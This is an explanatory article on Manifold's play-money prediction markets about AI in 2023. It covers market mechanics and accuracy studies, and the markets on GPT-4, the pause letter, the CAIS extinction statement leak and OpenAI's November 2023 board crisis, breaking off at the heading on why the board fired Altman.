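# Manifold's prediction markets on AI in 2023

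## How Manifold worked in 2023 and how accurate it was

Manifold is a website that runs prediction markets, where people trade shares whose value depends on a future event. A share might pay one unit if a company releases a product by June and nothing otherwise, so a trader who thinks the release is 70% likely expects to profit by buying at any price below 0.70. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down, and people read the current price as the traders' joint estimate of the probability. Manifold uses play money called mana (Ṁ) and lets any user open a market on any question. In 2023 its users opened many markets on artificial intelligence, on questions ranging from when new models would be released to whether AI would kill everyone.

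Austin Chen and the brothers James and Stephen Grugett founded Manifold in late 2021 and opened it to the public a few months later. James Grugett later recalled that nearly everyone they consulted, including partners at the start-up investor Y Combinator, thought it was crazy to let people create a market, trade in it and then decide the outcome themselves. The first users came largely through Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. He gave the founders a grant and sent his readers to the prototype. Many of those readers belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, or to the forum LessWrong. People in both groups had worried about AI for years and already liked putting numbers on their beliefs. The founders also announced Manifold on the Effective Altruism Forum and stressed that it was free to join. Some early users worked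 in AI, and a few traded on what they knew from work.

### From question to resolution

A market's creator wrote the question, described what would count as a yes, and chose a date for trading to stop. The creator also paid a fee in mana (Ṁ), which became the market's liquidity, the pool of shares that the site's software traded from. Manifold's 2022 *Guide to Market Types* gives the fee as Ṁ100, and its later FAQ gives the default starting liquidity as Ṁ50. New users received Ṁ500 free and could buy more at Ṁ100 to the dollar. They could not turn mana back into cash, but they could have the company donate it to charity at the same rate.

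Traders bought YES or NO shares, each worth Ṁ1 if its side won, and could sell them before the market closed. They could also leave a limit order, a standing offer to trade at a stated price. For example, someone who put the chance of a Mars landing by 2030 at 30% or less could offer to buy NO at 30%. The order would be matched with any YES bets that would otherwise have pushed the price above 30%, until the money behind it ran out. One user with a large enough order could therefore hold the price steady while dozens of others traded against it.

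Once the answer was known, the creator resolved the market. Resolving to YES or NO paid the winning side in full. A creator who thought the answer was between YES and NO could resolve to a percentage. At 30%, each YES share paid Ṁ0.30 and each NO share Ṁ0.70. Resolving to N/A cancelled the market and undid the trades, so people who had sold at a profit lost that profit and occasionally ended up with a negative balance.

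Traders were vulnerable to creators who resolved markets wrongly, by mistake or for profit. When the site opened, Alexander noted in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* that traders had no recourse if this happened. According to Manifold's FAQ, creators could use their own judgment, resolutions were irreversible, and the company would intervene only in exceptional circumstances. In practice, it was sometimes willing to promise more. In May 2023, a new user opened a market on whether a prominent statement on AI risk would appear by the end of the month, then bought YES heavily. Other traders suspected the user planned to resolve it YES regardless. According to *A Manifold market leaked the AI extinction statement*, an account by a Manifold staff member, the team promised to correct a false resolution so that people could bet on the event rather than on the creator's honesty. Without such a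 promise, a market's price strictly reflected the chance that the creator would resolve it YES, which was usually the same as the chance of the event but might differ on vaguely worded AI questions.

### How a trade moved the price

Trades did not need a human counterparty, because the software quoted a price at all times using a formula that Manifold describes in its guide. One YES share and one NO share together always pay Ṁ1, so the software could turn every mana it received into one of each. It then gave the trader enough shares of the chosen kind to keep *y*^*p* × *n*^(1−*p*) unchanged, where *y* and *n* are the numbers of YES and NO shares in the pool and *p* is the probability at which the creator opened the market. For a market that opens at 50%, this keeps the product *y* × *n* constant, and the price of a YES share is *n* / (*y* + *n*).

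Take a pool of 100 YES and 100 NO shares. The product is 10,000 and the price is 100/200, or 50%. A trader spends Ṁ50 on YES, and, leaving fees aside, the following happens:

1. The software converts the Ṁ50 into 50 YES and 50 NO shares and adds them to the pool, which now holds 150 of each.
2. To bring the product back to 10,000 with 150 NO shares in the pool, only 10,000/150 = 66.7 YES shares may remain.
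3. The trader receives the difference, 150 − 66.7 = 83.3 YES shares.
4. The new price is 150 / (66.7 + 150), or 69%.

The trader has paid an average of Ṁ0.60 a share and will gain Ṁ33.3 if the answer is yes or lose Ṁ50 if it is no. The software library *prediction_market*, which reimplements the formula, includes a test at twice this scale, in which spending Ṁ100 in a pool of 200 and 200 returns 166 shares after rounding down.

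So fifty cents' worth of mana moved this market by 19 percentage points. The same bet would have moved the price from 50% to 80% in a pool of 50 and 50, but only to 51% in a pool of 2,000 and 2,000. Manifold deepened the pools of popular markets by adding Ṁ20 for each new trader up to the hundredth, according to its page *Does a market's liquidity increase as more people trade?* Trading volume alone did not deepen a pool. A modest bet could still sharply move the price of a yes/no market in which users had already exchanged Ṁ100,000, because the shares they had bought were no longer in the pool.

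In the first days of the market on the AI risk statement, one user's bets of about Ṁ300, or three dollars, produced visible spikes. Other traders pushed the price back down each time, though the user turned out to be right. Such corrections happen only if other traders are watching the market. In 2025 a student posting on Manifold compared its markets with identical ones on Polymarket, a site that uses cryptocurrency, and found a few neglected questions that Manifold's users had left mispriced for some time. In one case Manifold showed roughly 85% while Polymarket showed 10%. A single price from a quiet market, or from the minutes after a large bet, is therefore poor evidence of what a crowd believed.

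### The surge in AI questions

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023, and Manifold's users responded with questions about both. *How well did Manifold predict GPT-4?* (2023), by a Manifold employee, reports that the GPT-4 release markets alone drew hundreds of traders. Another user asked whether any language model would "strongly surpass" ChatGPT before the end of 2024, and by the start of May 2023 had rewritten the rules in response to comments. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* (2023) covered the markets Alexander found most interesting that month. The first had dropped after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was not training GPT-5, and the second was about how well language models would play chess in five years. Polymarket, where users could not create their own questions, had three open markets on AI at the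 time.

The size of the surge is harder to establish because there seems to be no published monthly count of AI markets or of the people trading in them. Expertium's *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* (2026) has the nearest figure, 4,215 resolved yes/no markets tagged "AI", compared with 6,146 on US politics. This count spans all the site's years and excludes markets that lasted less than a week or had fewer than three traders, a filter that removed about a third of markets across the site. For scale, one trader put the number of markets of every kind created on Manifold in 2024 at 53,315. Public copies of the site's data, such as *manifold baseline curated v0*, record when each market opened, so someone could use them to count new AI markets by month.

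### Whether the prices were any good

The evidence that Manifold's defenders cited most in 2023 was a calibration study by Vincent Luczkow, a user of the site. Prices are well calibrated if events priced at 10% happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for other prices. In October 2022, as Rational Animations' *Predicting the future with the power of the Internet* recounts, Luczkow took every yes/no market on the site, recorded its price halfway through its life, grouped the markets by that price and checked what share of each group had resolved YES. The shares almost matched the prices, and the match looked even closer in an update in June 2023. Manifold's own graph for 20 November 2023, which *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) reproduces, shows much the same pattern, with markets priced near 40% having resolved YES around 40% of the time.

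The choice of the midpoint matters because traders can't know when it is. A question like "Will GPT-4 come out by December?" ends early if the answer is yes, so the study can identify the midpoint only in hindsight. Good calibration is also a modest achievement. By Expertium's count, about 36% of Manifold's markets resolve YES, so a site that priced every question at 36% would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

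Expertium, working with far more data, also found the midpoint prices less accurate than Luczkow had. On average, prices were about 8 percentage points too high three days after markets opened, about 6 points too high at the midpoint, and 1 point off three days before resolution. The two results may not conflict, because Expertium's sample includes 6,082 markets on people's New Year's resolutions for 2024, which traders badly overpriced and which Luczkow's sample could not have contained. Expertium suspected that these markets explain much of the bias. A commenter also pointed out that filtering markets by their eventual length and number of traders uses information from the future. Expertium agreed and began redoing the analysis, so the exact figures are uncertain.

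A Brier score measures more than calibration. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. Lower is better, and forecasts score best when they are both confident and right. The best-known comparison of this kind is Nikos Bosse's *Predictive performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets* (2023). Metaculus is a forecasting site where users state probabilities directly and the site combines them. Bosse used the 64 resolved yes/no questions that a bot run by a user, David Glidden, had copied from Metaculus to Manifold. For each question, Bosse averaged the Brier score over the period when both versions were open. Manifold scored 0.107 and Metaculus 0.084, which correspond to typical misses of about 33 and 29 percentage points. Metaculus did better on 48 of the 64 questions. When Bosse redrew the set of questions at random 100,000 times,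 Metaculus scored better every time.

Bosse worked for Metaculus and said so at the top. Play money cannot explain Metaculus's lead over Manifold, since Metaculus also rewarded its forecasters with points. The market format may not explain it either, because Metaculus had many more forecasters on these questions and, as Astral Codex Ten observed at the time, Bosse did not adjust for that. (Bosse's hunch was that Metaculus would still have won with equal numbers.) All the questions came from Metaculus and suited its users. Glidden had chosen them by personal taste, mostly from the site's effective altruism category and on the war in Ukraine. Forecasts about the same war tend to be right or wrong together, so the 64 questions amount to fewer than 64 independent tests. Some of the questions may well have concerned AI, but Bosse gives no breakdown by subject, so the result is weak evidence about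 AI markets in particular.

A later test dealt with some of these problems. In January 2023 Alexander asked readers to forecast fifty questions about the coming year, and Manifold opened markets on the same fifty, with about 150 traders on average. Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024) reports where each method would have placed among the contestants:

| Forecast | Percentile |
|---|---|
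| Median "superforecaster" (someone with an outstanding record) | 70th |
| Manifold's prices | 89th |
| Plain average of all contestants | 95th |
| Metaculus | 99.5th |

Manifold beat 89% of individuals, but Alexander calculated that the median guess of 150 randomly chosen contestants would have beaten Manifold's 150 or so traders. This suggests that the market mechanism was losing information, and Alexander asked for someone to check the result. *Manifold Markets isn't very good* offers one possible reason. The errors of careless traders cancel out only if they point in different directions, and they may not on a site whose users resemble each other. However, fifty questions from one year are a small sample, and the traders were not a random draw from the contestants.

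The evidence on play money itself is more favorable. According to Manifold's *Calibration* page, Manifold forecast the 2022 US midterm elections more accurately than the real-money markets and almost as accurately as the polling site FiveThirtyEight. The comparison covers only one night of closely linked races, but it is consistent with earlier research, cited in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, that found accuracy depended on having a knowledgeable and motivated group of traders, not on whether they could win cash.

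The best available accuracy figures for AI questions are Expertium's skill scores. A score of 1 means perfect forecasts, and 0 means forecasts no better than always predicting the share of markets on that topic that resolve YES. The scores cover all years, not just 2023, and a market can have more than one topic tag.

| Tag | Markets | Resolved YES | 3 days after opening | Midpoint | 3 days before resolution |
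|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 333 | 37% | 0.305 | 0.403 | 0.671 |
| US politics | 6,146 | 36% | 0.253 | 0.382 | 0.671 |
| OpenAI | 1,314 | 34% | 0.230 | 0.402 | 0.683 |
| AI (all) | 4,215 | 32% | 0.165 | 0.312 | 0.637 |
| Technical AI timelines | 962 | 37% | 0.156 | 0.295 | 0.631 |
| AI safety | 464 | 24% | 0.109 | 0.275 | 0.656 |

Traders were about as accurate on OpenAI and ChatGPT as on American politics, but clearly less accurate on AI safety, at least early on. Expertium had no explanation for the difference. The length of the markets may be part of the reason, since across the whole site, prices in markets that went on to last about a year held almost no information beyond the base rate in their first few days. Accuracy improved mostly over the first Ṁ1,000 of trading and not at all beyond Ṁ10,000, so heavy trading on the most famous AI questions did not necessarily make their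 prices more accurate. The table includes only resolved markets, which leaves out the questions on extinction and distant AI milestones that were still open. Manifold had to lend traders back part of their stakes on those questions to make betting worthwhile.

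## Markets on GPT-4, the pause letter and what the labs would do

### GPT-4 and the Bing chatbot

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, after Manifold's users had spent months betting on the date in markets with different deadlines. In late 2022 they expected it soon. Prices fell at the start of 2023, then rose sharply in February, when Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, that many people suspected was GPT-4. They jumped again on 9 March, when Andreas Braun, the chief technology officer of Microsoft Germany, said at an AI event that the release was imminent. His remark was public and came only five days before the launch, so the jump is weak evidence of foresight. A separate market on whether GPT-4 would come out "in the next couple months" had 37 traders and a last price of 99%, according to *Markets by Matt C. Wilson* on Accrue, a website that tracks prediction markets.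 Accrue's figures are final prices, not resolutions.

A Manifold employee went to two social gatherings around this time and at each met someone who claimed to be betting on GPT-4 with inside information. One of them had bet everything on a release by a certain date and lost when OpenAI allegedly delayed the launch. The February price charts show several large YES bets, which the employee suspected came from insiders, but the accounts were anonymous. A careful insider would also have avoided such spikes by placing a large limit order just above the current price, which buys shares near that price from traders who disagree.

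A user called Reality Quotient ran two markets on Bing. In January, Fortune (2023) relayed a report that Microsoft would build ChatGPT into Bing, possibly before the end of March. The larger market, in which 136 people traded, was on whether this would happen by that deadline. Microsoft launched its chatbot in early February. Accrue's *Markets by Reality Quotient* lists the market's last price as 91%, perhaps short of 100% because Microsoft said the new Bing ran a more advanced model than ChatGPT. The smaller market, on whether Bing would have a chatbot in search before Google, ended at 98%.

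The other market was about which model Bing was running. It was GPT-4, but Microsoft did not confirm this until OpenAI's launch, and the price stayed between 50% and 60%. A constant forecast of 55% would have earned a Brier score of 0.20, compared with 0.25 for a coin flip. Insiders may have traded in the release markets, but they did not reveal the answer in this one.

Traders also bet on GPT-4's design in a numbered series of markets run by Vincent Luczkow, who did the calibration study. Accrue's *Markets by Vincent Luczkow* lists last prices of 96% for GPT-4 having had some training by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and 91% for OpenAI publishing a paper with it. The biggest market, with 169 traders, was on whether GPT-4 would be a "dense" model, which uses all its parameters on every piece of text. It ended at 1%, although OpenAI had not published the architecture,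 so traders had to rely on leaks and inference. Polymarket had the same problem with a market on GPT-4's size. GPT-4 came out about a month after that market opened, but Astral Codex Ten noted in April that OpenAI had not said how many parameters it had.

### The Monty Fall puzzle

One of Manifold's most popular GPT-4 markets was on whether the model would solve a variant of the Monty Hall problem. In the original puzzle, a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. You pick door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to show a goat and offers you door 2 instead. Switching is better because door 2 has a two-thirds chance of hiding the car.

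In the variant, the host doesn't know where the car is and reveals the goat behind door 3 by falling over. Manifold's *Will GPT-5 get the Monty Fall problem correct?*, a follow-up market, gives the full wording and counts "no advantage" as the right answer. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. Before the fall, each door has a 1/3 chance of hiding the car.
2. If the car is behind door 1, a host who stumbles into door 2 or 3 at random reveals the goat behind door 3 half the time.
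3. If the car is behind door 2, he also does so half the time. (A host who knew where the car was would have had to open door 3, and this is what makes switching pay in the original.)
4. If the car is behind door 3, he cannot reveal a goat there at all.
5. Doors 1 and 2 are therefore equally likely, at 1/2 each.

Some traders disputed this. One argued that switching is right because the host never falls into the contestant's own door, which makes the puzzle equivalent to the original. But the answer is 1/2 even if the host can't fall into that door, as long as where he falls doesn't depend on where the car is. Another trader thought the wording was so ambiguous that human experts would disagree, and that any price above 70% or below 30% on the GPT-5 version was overconfident.

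The price of the GPT-4 market rose more steadily than the Manifold employee had ever seen on the site, but GPT-4 then got the puzzle wrong. People who repeated the test reported no correct answers in seven attempts and none in ten, so the failure wasn't just bad luck on a single try. Much of the traders' confidence came from Bing, which had solved the puzzle in its "precise" mode. They expected GPT-4 to be stronger than Bing, not knowing that Bing was GPT-4 with different settings. Small changes in settings or wording could determine whether a model solved the puzzle. In later tests, ChatGPT's older model, GPT-3.5, answered correctly once a user made it clear that the puzzle was a variation on the original.

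A smooth climb like this one is suspicious, because traders who foresee a rise can profit by buying immediately, which should push the price up all at once. A slow rise can reflect a steady supply of good news, but it can also mean that traders are treating the trend itself as evidence.

### The pause letter

Two weeks after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called for a public, verifiable pause that included every key company, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. During the pause, the labs would write shared safety rules, and outside experts would check compliance. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause*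 (2023), the request covered only the largest training runs at a handful of companies, and the threshold could be based on the amount of computation.

Someone leaked the embargoed letter on social media, and pranksters added false signatures before the institute was ready. Even so, within days the institute counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the letter's signatories.

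Few people expected the pause letter to work. In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi supported the letter but thought a pause was unlikely. He thought a pause would barely slow progress, since the labs could still gather data and improve GPT-4, and that its value would be in showing that rivals could coordinate at all. Critics argued that a pause might become permanent, that calling for one too early would weaken later warnings, and that the letter gave no way to tell when it was safe to resume.

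A Manifold market on whether the letter would bring a pause of six months or more closed on 28 September 2023. The labs would have had to stop almost at once to complete a six-month pause by then, and they did not. Six days before the market closed, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that work on advanced AI was "still charging ahead". The closest thing to a pause came in April, when Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and, as Astral Codex Ten quoted him, "won't for some time", but OpenAI had its own reasons and had not joined its competitors in any agreement.

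Robert Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, had asked a less demanding question, apparently before the letter existed. His market, *Will OpenAI or DeepMind make a public announcement*, would resolve YES if either lab said publicly by the end of June 2023 that it intended to slow or delay some of its AI research so that safety work could catch up. Several of the 101 traders thought it should already have resolved YES, because Altman had said that OpenAI held finished models back for months to check that they were safe. Others replied that this delayed a model's release, not the research. Wiblin had written "research" in the description, but the title mentioned only delaying "some work that would improve AI capabilities", which left room for the dispute. He asked whether anyone knew of a statement that would count, and resolved the market NO on 25 August.

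The traders' comments show why most of them bet on NO. One said that a company that took safety seriously had no reason to slow down, since others would carry on. The Future of Life Institute saw the same competitive pressure but concluded that the labs might welcome a pause, because a public commitment by all of them would free each from the fear of falling behind. Another trader took OpenAI's refusal to comment on the letter as a sign that no announcement was coming. A third joked about buying NO partly to encourage a YES. Buying NO does lower the price of YES, which increases the reward for anyone able to bring the event about.

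Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher and forecaster who had criticized the letter, asked about government action instead. His Manifold market, *Will the US government commit to legal restrictions*, had much stricter conditions than most creators set. It required the United States to commit by 1 January 2025 to limits on large training runs through an executive order, a law or a binding agency rule, though enforcement could come later. The commitment had to define "large" with a specific threshold, such as 100 billion parameters, give a start date, and restrict the runs, for instance by requiring permits or penalizing labs that failed to meet safety requirements.

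In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report training runs above a computing threshold, but not to get permission for them. A looser question about whether the government would "regulate" large training runs might well have resolved YES. Barnett's market, which had 80 traders, resolved NO on 6 January 2025. One trader had put the chance at 15–20% in a comment, but the comment is undated, so it isn't evidence of the market's price in 2023.

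Questions on a lab pause continued after 2023. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024) opened on 1 March 2024 and asked whether any of the three would announce, before 2026, a pause of any length on all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons. Manifold's *[Metaculus] Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause*, which copied the question and its eventual resolution, was at 12% in a copy of the page that appears to date from late 2024 and at 4% in February 2025. The Metaculus forecast was 2.5% at one point in 2025, and by October a page for a related question by jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) listed it at 0.1%. Part of the fall is to be expected as a deadline approaches and nothing happens. Manifold's price may also have been too high because betting against an unlikely event ties up mana for months and earns little.

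None of these markets could show whether the letter did any good. Axios judged that its organizers had failed to win a pause but might be succeeding in the longer term, since the letter had made it more normal to voice deep fears about AI and voters had begun raising them with pollsters. Polls might have shifted anyway after ChatGPT and GPT-4, and a yes/no market on a pause cannot separate the letter's effect from theirs. The idea of slowing down has survived in a different form. In July 2026, AI company employees signed a letter asking for tools to pace AI development, but Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that the signers he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause later, not a pause now.

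### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a single sentence saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The pause letter had demanded a specific policy on a fixed schedule, but CAIS later explained that its own statement was meant to establish a consensus that the risk was real. Some Manifold users had been betting on the statement's release for ten days.

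On 20 May, a user called Quinesweeper, who knew that a statement was being prepared, opened three markets on whether another well-recognized letter or statement on AI risk would appear by the end of May, June or July. Traders with no reason to expect one within ten days pushed the May market from its opening price of 50% down to 10%. Only one person bought YES on the first day, a well-known user called firstuserhere who worked in AI. Quinesweeper joined in on 21 May, and Manifold promised to correct any false resolution.

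Around 23 May, CAIS privately asked Quinesweeper to delete the market. He sold his YES shares, which briefly lowered the market's probability, and asked Manifold whether it could delete markets "at the request of an organisation", without naming CAIS. Austin Chen replied that the company had no policy of deleting markets to protect confidential information. Staff suggested less drastic steps, such as hiding comments, but warned that these might attract attention. Quinesweeper unlisted the market, hid some comments and changed his username, which had been his real name. Users noticed all of this and started sharing links to the market.

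Meanwhile, a user called Hyperion had seen the statement, the list of signatories and the release date, and told two others on 23 May. All three bet heavily on YES. Firstuserhere had at first only suspected that a statement existed, but he recognized former colleagues among the buyers and got the release date from them. He had already told other traders, truthfully at the time, that he had no inside information. Once he knew the date, he stopped commenting, let them go on believing this and kept buying through large limit orders.

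With so many informed buyers, the price should have risen close to 100%. It stayed near 50% for several reasons:

- Several insiders agreed not to buy above 55%, so that they could keep accumulating cheap shares from people betting NO.
- They and other users flooded the comments with memes and copied text, and some traders concluded that people were buying YES as a joke.
- Two users, Mira and MayMeta, made money from the swings by offering to buy YES at 40% and NO at 60%. A YES share at Ṁ0.40 and a NO share at Ṁ0.40 together cost Ṁ0.80 and always pay Ṁ1. Such orders also pull the price back toward the middle.
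- The markets for June and July made the date look uncertain even to people who believed that a statement was coming.

The last of these misled Jack, one of the site's best forecasters. He was 95% sure that someone had inside information, but he inferred that the release date was not fixed, because firstuserhere was paying up to 90% in the June and July markets and, until the last few days, only 30–40% in the May one. On 29 May he put the chance of a May release at 55%. He bet on NO for May and YES for the later months, and lost a sizable sum overall. He recalled that large orders for NO had been far easier to fill than orders for YES. In hindsight this was a warning, because somebody was willing to sell him as much NO as he wanted.

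Mira privately confronted firstuserhere near the end, then stopped trading both sides and put more than Ṁ150,000 (about $1,500) on YES. On the morning of the release, Katja Grace, an AI researcher who had signed the statement, stayed up until 2 a.m. in California refreshing the CAIS web page. She waited until the text was public before buying, and moved the price from 59% to 92%. CAIS announced the statement on Twitter 24 minutes later. The May market resolved YES.

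Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, said afterwards that the market had created an unnecessary risk. If the news had broken early, CAIS might have had no press release or statement ready for journalists. He granted that the market gave people a better idea of whether a statement was coming, but argued that a botched release would have left the public worse informed overall, much as rushing out an unfinished book would. Google had indexed the statement by mistake, so a determined searcher could have found it before its release.

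Manifold partly apologized in its reply. The employee who wrote up the episode accepted that an early leak could have weakened the statement, but said that CAIS had never contacted the company directly, so staff learned whose announcement it was only after publication. The company would still probably not delete such markets, because it valued transparency and a deletion would draw attention. The employee conceded that the market had brought little benefit compared with its risk. A very low price might have prompted someone to start work on a statement, but the market's creator already knew that one existed.

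Some readers were harsher. One, apparently a lawyer, pointed out that trading on a client's confidences would bring a long suspension in that profession, and thought the harm far outweighed the value of learning of the statement a few days early. People who fear leaks share less with their colleagues, and accuracy scores don't measure that harm. The market's accuracy was also mixed. Several outsiders worked out a week or two ahead that a statement was coming. But the best-informed traders were deliberately holding the price down, so a visitor who took the 50% shown on 29 May for the crowd's honest estimate would have been misled. Hyperion concluded more broadly that insiders traded heavily in many of Manifold's AI markets.

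### Announcements and promises from the labs

Firstuserhere later ran a market of his own on OpenAI's first developer conference, scheduled for 6 November 2023. In Manifold's *OpenAI DevDay predictions*, anyone could add a possible announcement and bet on it separately. The market had 104 traders, and at least twenty answers resolved YES, including a model called GPT-4 Turbo, a price cut, and a marketplace for chatbots that users had built. That total overstates how well the crowd predicted the event, because one answer was that somebody on Twitter would make fun of Sam Altman, and several others overlapped, including three about how much text GPT-4 could handle at once.

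Firstuserhere had not been able to watch the whole event, so he asked the traders for help resolving the answers, closing the market first so that their bets would not bias their advice. Traders complained that he had resolved some answers as NO before the day was over, and he asked Manifold's administrators to reverse those decisions where necessary. One answer, that OpenAI would give full access to a model, was still near 50% after the main presentation. It resolved YES after traders pointed to a speech-recognition model and an image component that OpenAI had released openly, though most bettors may not have had such releases in mind.

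The price cut also settled Reality Quotient's markets on whether GPT-4 would become cheaper by the end of each quarter. According to Accrue, the third-quarter market ended at 1% and the fourth-quarter market at 99%. The second-quarter market, which had only seven traders, ended at 26% although no cut had come. Accrue's *Markets by hyperion* shows that Hyperion's market on whether anyone would match GPT-4 by October 2023 drew 88 traders and ended at 2%.

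Markets on the labs' safety work were harder to interpret, even after they resolved. In Manifold's *Will OpenAI give early access to GPT-5*, users bet on whether OpenAI would let any of several alignment organizations, which try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, use the model by the end of 2024. It resolved NO on 11 February 2025. OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until that August, so the result may reflect the model's schedule more than the company's willingness to share it. In Manifold's *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research*, the team, which OpenAI set up in July 2023, had until 2027 to succeed. The market's creator admitted that the test was subjective and promised not to bet. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, and the market resolved NO on 17 May, before anyone had to decide what counted as a breakthrough.

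## Markets during the OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman eleven days after the company's developer conference, and five days after firing him it agreed to take him back. Within hours of the firing, Manifold's users opened markets on who would run the company, what Altman would do next, why the board had acted and whether the firing had made AI safer. The first two questions were soon settled, but traders were still arguing about the board's reasons and the effect on safety long afterwards.

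### From the firing to the return

- Friday 17 November: The board dismissed Altman, saying that he "was not consistently candid" with it. Robison (2023), in *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO*, reported that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would be interim chief executive. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, lost his post as the board's chairman and resigned.
- Saturday 18 November: Altman discussed a return while major investors pressed the board to reverse its decision, according to Clark, Mascarenhas and Gardizy, in *If Sam Altman Returns to OpenAI, Board Will Go*.
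- Sunday 19 November: Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. The talks failed, and by the end of the night the board had replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as Robison (2023) wrote in *OpenAI names Twitch cofounder Emmett Shear new interim CEO*.
- Monday 20 November: Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, said it was hiring Altman. Most of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it too, although he was one of the four directors behind the firing.
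- Wednesday 22 November: OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return. The new board would consist of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo, the only one of the three who had also sat on the old board.
- Wednesday 29 November: OpenAI formally reinstated him, as reported by Metz (2023), in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO*.

### Who would run OpenAI

Manifold had had a market on Altman's job since September. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023), its price held steady until the day of the firing and then collapsed. The graph embedded in other websites showed a gradual decline from October, as if somebody had seen the firing coming, but Scott Alexander attributed this to a software bug. The steady price gives no sign of early insider buying like that before the extinction statement.

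Manifold traders' first forecasts were poor. Within a day of the firing, Murati led the market on who would be the next permanent chief executive. Traders thought Altman probably would not return within a year and was most likely to found another company. After the press reported that he might come back, Manifold's prices were about 50% for a return and 38% for another AI company.

A larger market, *Will Sam Altman be the CEO of OpenAI*, was about whether he would hold the job at the end of 2024, and it drew 633 traders. At some point during the crisis, someone bought YES at 11%. In the comments, traders treated changes in the price as a sign of news. One saw it rise and asked whether there was a report of Altman returning. Another, who was betting on NO, joked that a few mana was a cheap way to find out who the OpenAI insiders were. The market stood at 93% in September 2024, and Altman was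 still chief executive at the end of that year. The price during the crisis was not quite a forecast of his return, though, because he could have come back and left again before the deadline.

Two real-money sites ran markets on nearly the same question. Polymarket's contract would pay out if Altman resumed his role by the end of 2023. Kalshi, a dollar-based American exchange, asked who OpenAI would announce as its next permanent chief executive by the end of 2024. The Polymarket prices below come from three reports by the news site CoinDesk: *OpenAI CEO Drama Makes a Market for Blockchain Betters* (2023), *Polymarket Traders Betting on Sam Altman's Fate Have Become Bipolar* and *Sam Altman to Return as OpenAI CEO Following In-Principle Agreement* (2023). The last Polymarket figure is calculated from traders' reported profits. The Kalshi column comes from the exchange's own account.

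| Time in the United States | Polymarket, Altman back | Kalshi, Altman next CEO |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday night, after the report of Shear's appointment | 10% | not yet open |
| Monday, by midday | low of 18%, then up to 50% | not yet open |
| Monday afternoon | 48–53% | opened at 4:45 pm Eastern |
| Monday evening | 55% | about 60% |
| Tuesday morning | – | about 60% |
| Tuesday afternoon | – | peak of 88% |
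| Tuesday, before the announcement | – | 76% |
| Wednesday, after the announcement | about 98% | closed |

On Monday evening, when the two can be compared, they were only about five points apart. Kalshi's later deadline could account for that.

Kalshi wrote afterwards that its traders had considered the return "a foregone conclusion" and had been "bullish on Altman's return from the start". But Kalshi's *OpenAI new CEO by December 2024?* (2023) shows that the market opened only on Monday afternoon, when Polymarket's price had already recovered to around 50%. Kalshi's traders therefore couldn't trade in this market on Sunday night, when the return looked least likely. A price of 60% also implies substantial doubt that Altman would return.

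None of these markets predicted Altman's return in any strong sense. Prices rose when the press reported talks, fell when the board appointed Shear, and rose again as employees revolted and Bloomberg reported new negotiations. Polymarket's 10% was a bad forecast, with a Brier score of 0.81, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. Traders also seem to have misjudged how fast events would move. When Polymarket's price implied a 55% chance that Altman would return by the end of the year, a smaller contract there implied a 68% chance that Shear would be chief executive at the end of that week. Together, the two prices implied at least a 23% chance that Altman would return after that week. OpenAI announced the agreement less than two days later, though it did not formally reinstate him until the following week.

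Still, the prices were useful to someone following the crisis on Monday. Polymarket's traders weighed the employees' threat against the announcements that OpenAI had a new chief executive and that Microsoft was hiring Altman, and by the afternoon they put his chances of returning at about even. A reader who saw only the announcements could easily have concluded that he was gone for good. The sums were modest. Struct's *Sam back as CEO of OpenAI* counts 225 traders and $367,000 in total volume, and Kalshi's market took in about $73,000. One Polymarket user, trading as Ilya Sutskever, lost about $10,000 betting against Altman's return.

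Traders overestimated the chance that Altman would go elsewhere. On Monday, Polymarket traders put the chance that he would announce a new company by that Friday at 24%, while Kalshi's market on a new company never rose above 9%. Metaculus' *Will Sam Altman and Greg Brockman start a new AI company* (2023) opened the day after the firing and resolved NO in January 2025. Its rules, which Manifold's *[Metaculus] Will Sam Altman and Greg Brockman start a new AI company* copied, required only that both men become founders or employees of the same company training large AI models, so joining a competitor would also have counted. If they had started work at Microsoft, even for a few days, the question might well have resolved YES despite their return to OpenAI.

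### Why the board fired him

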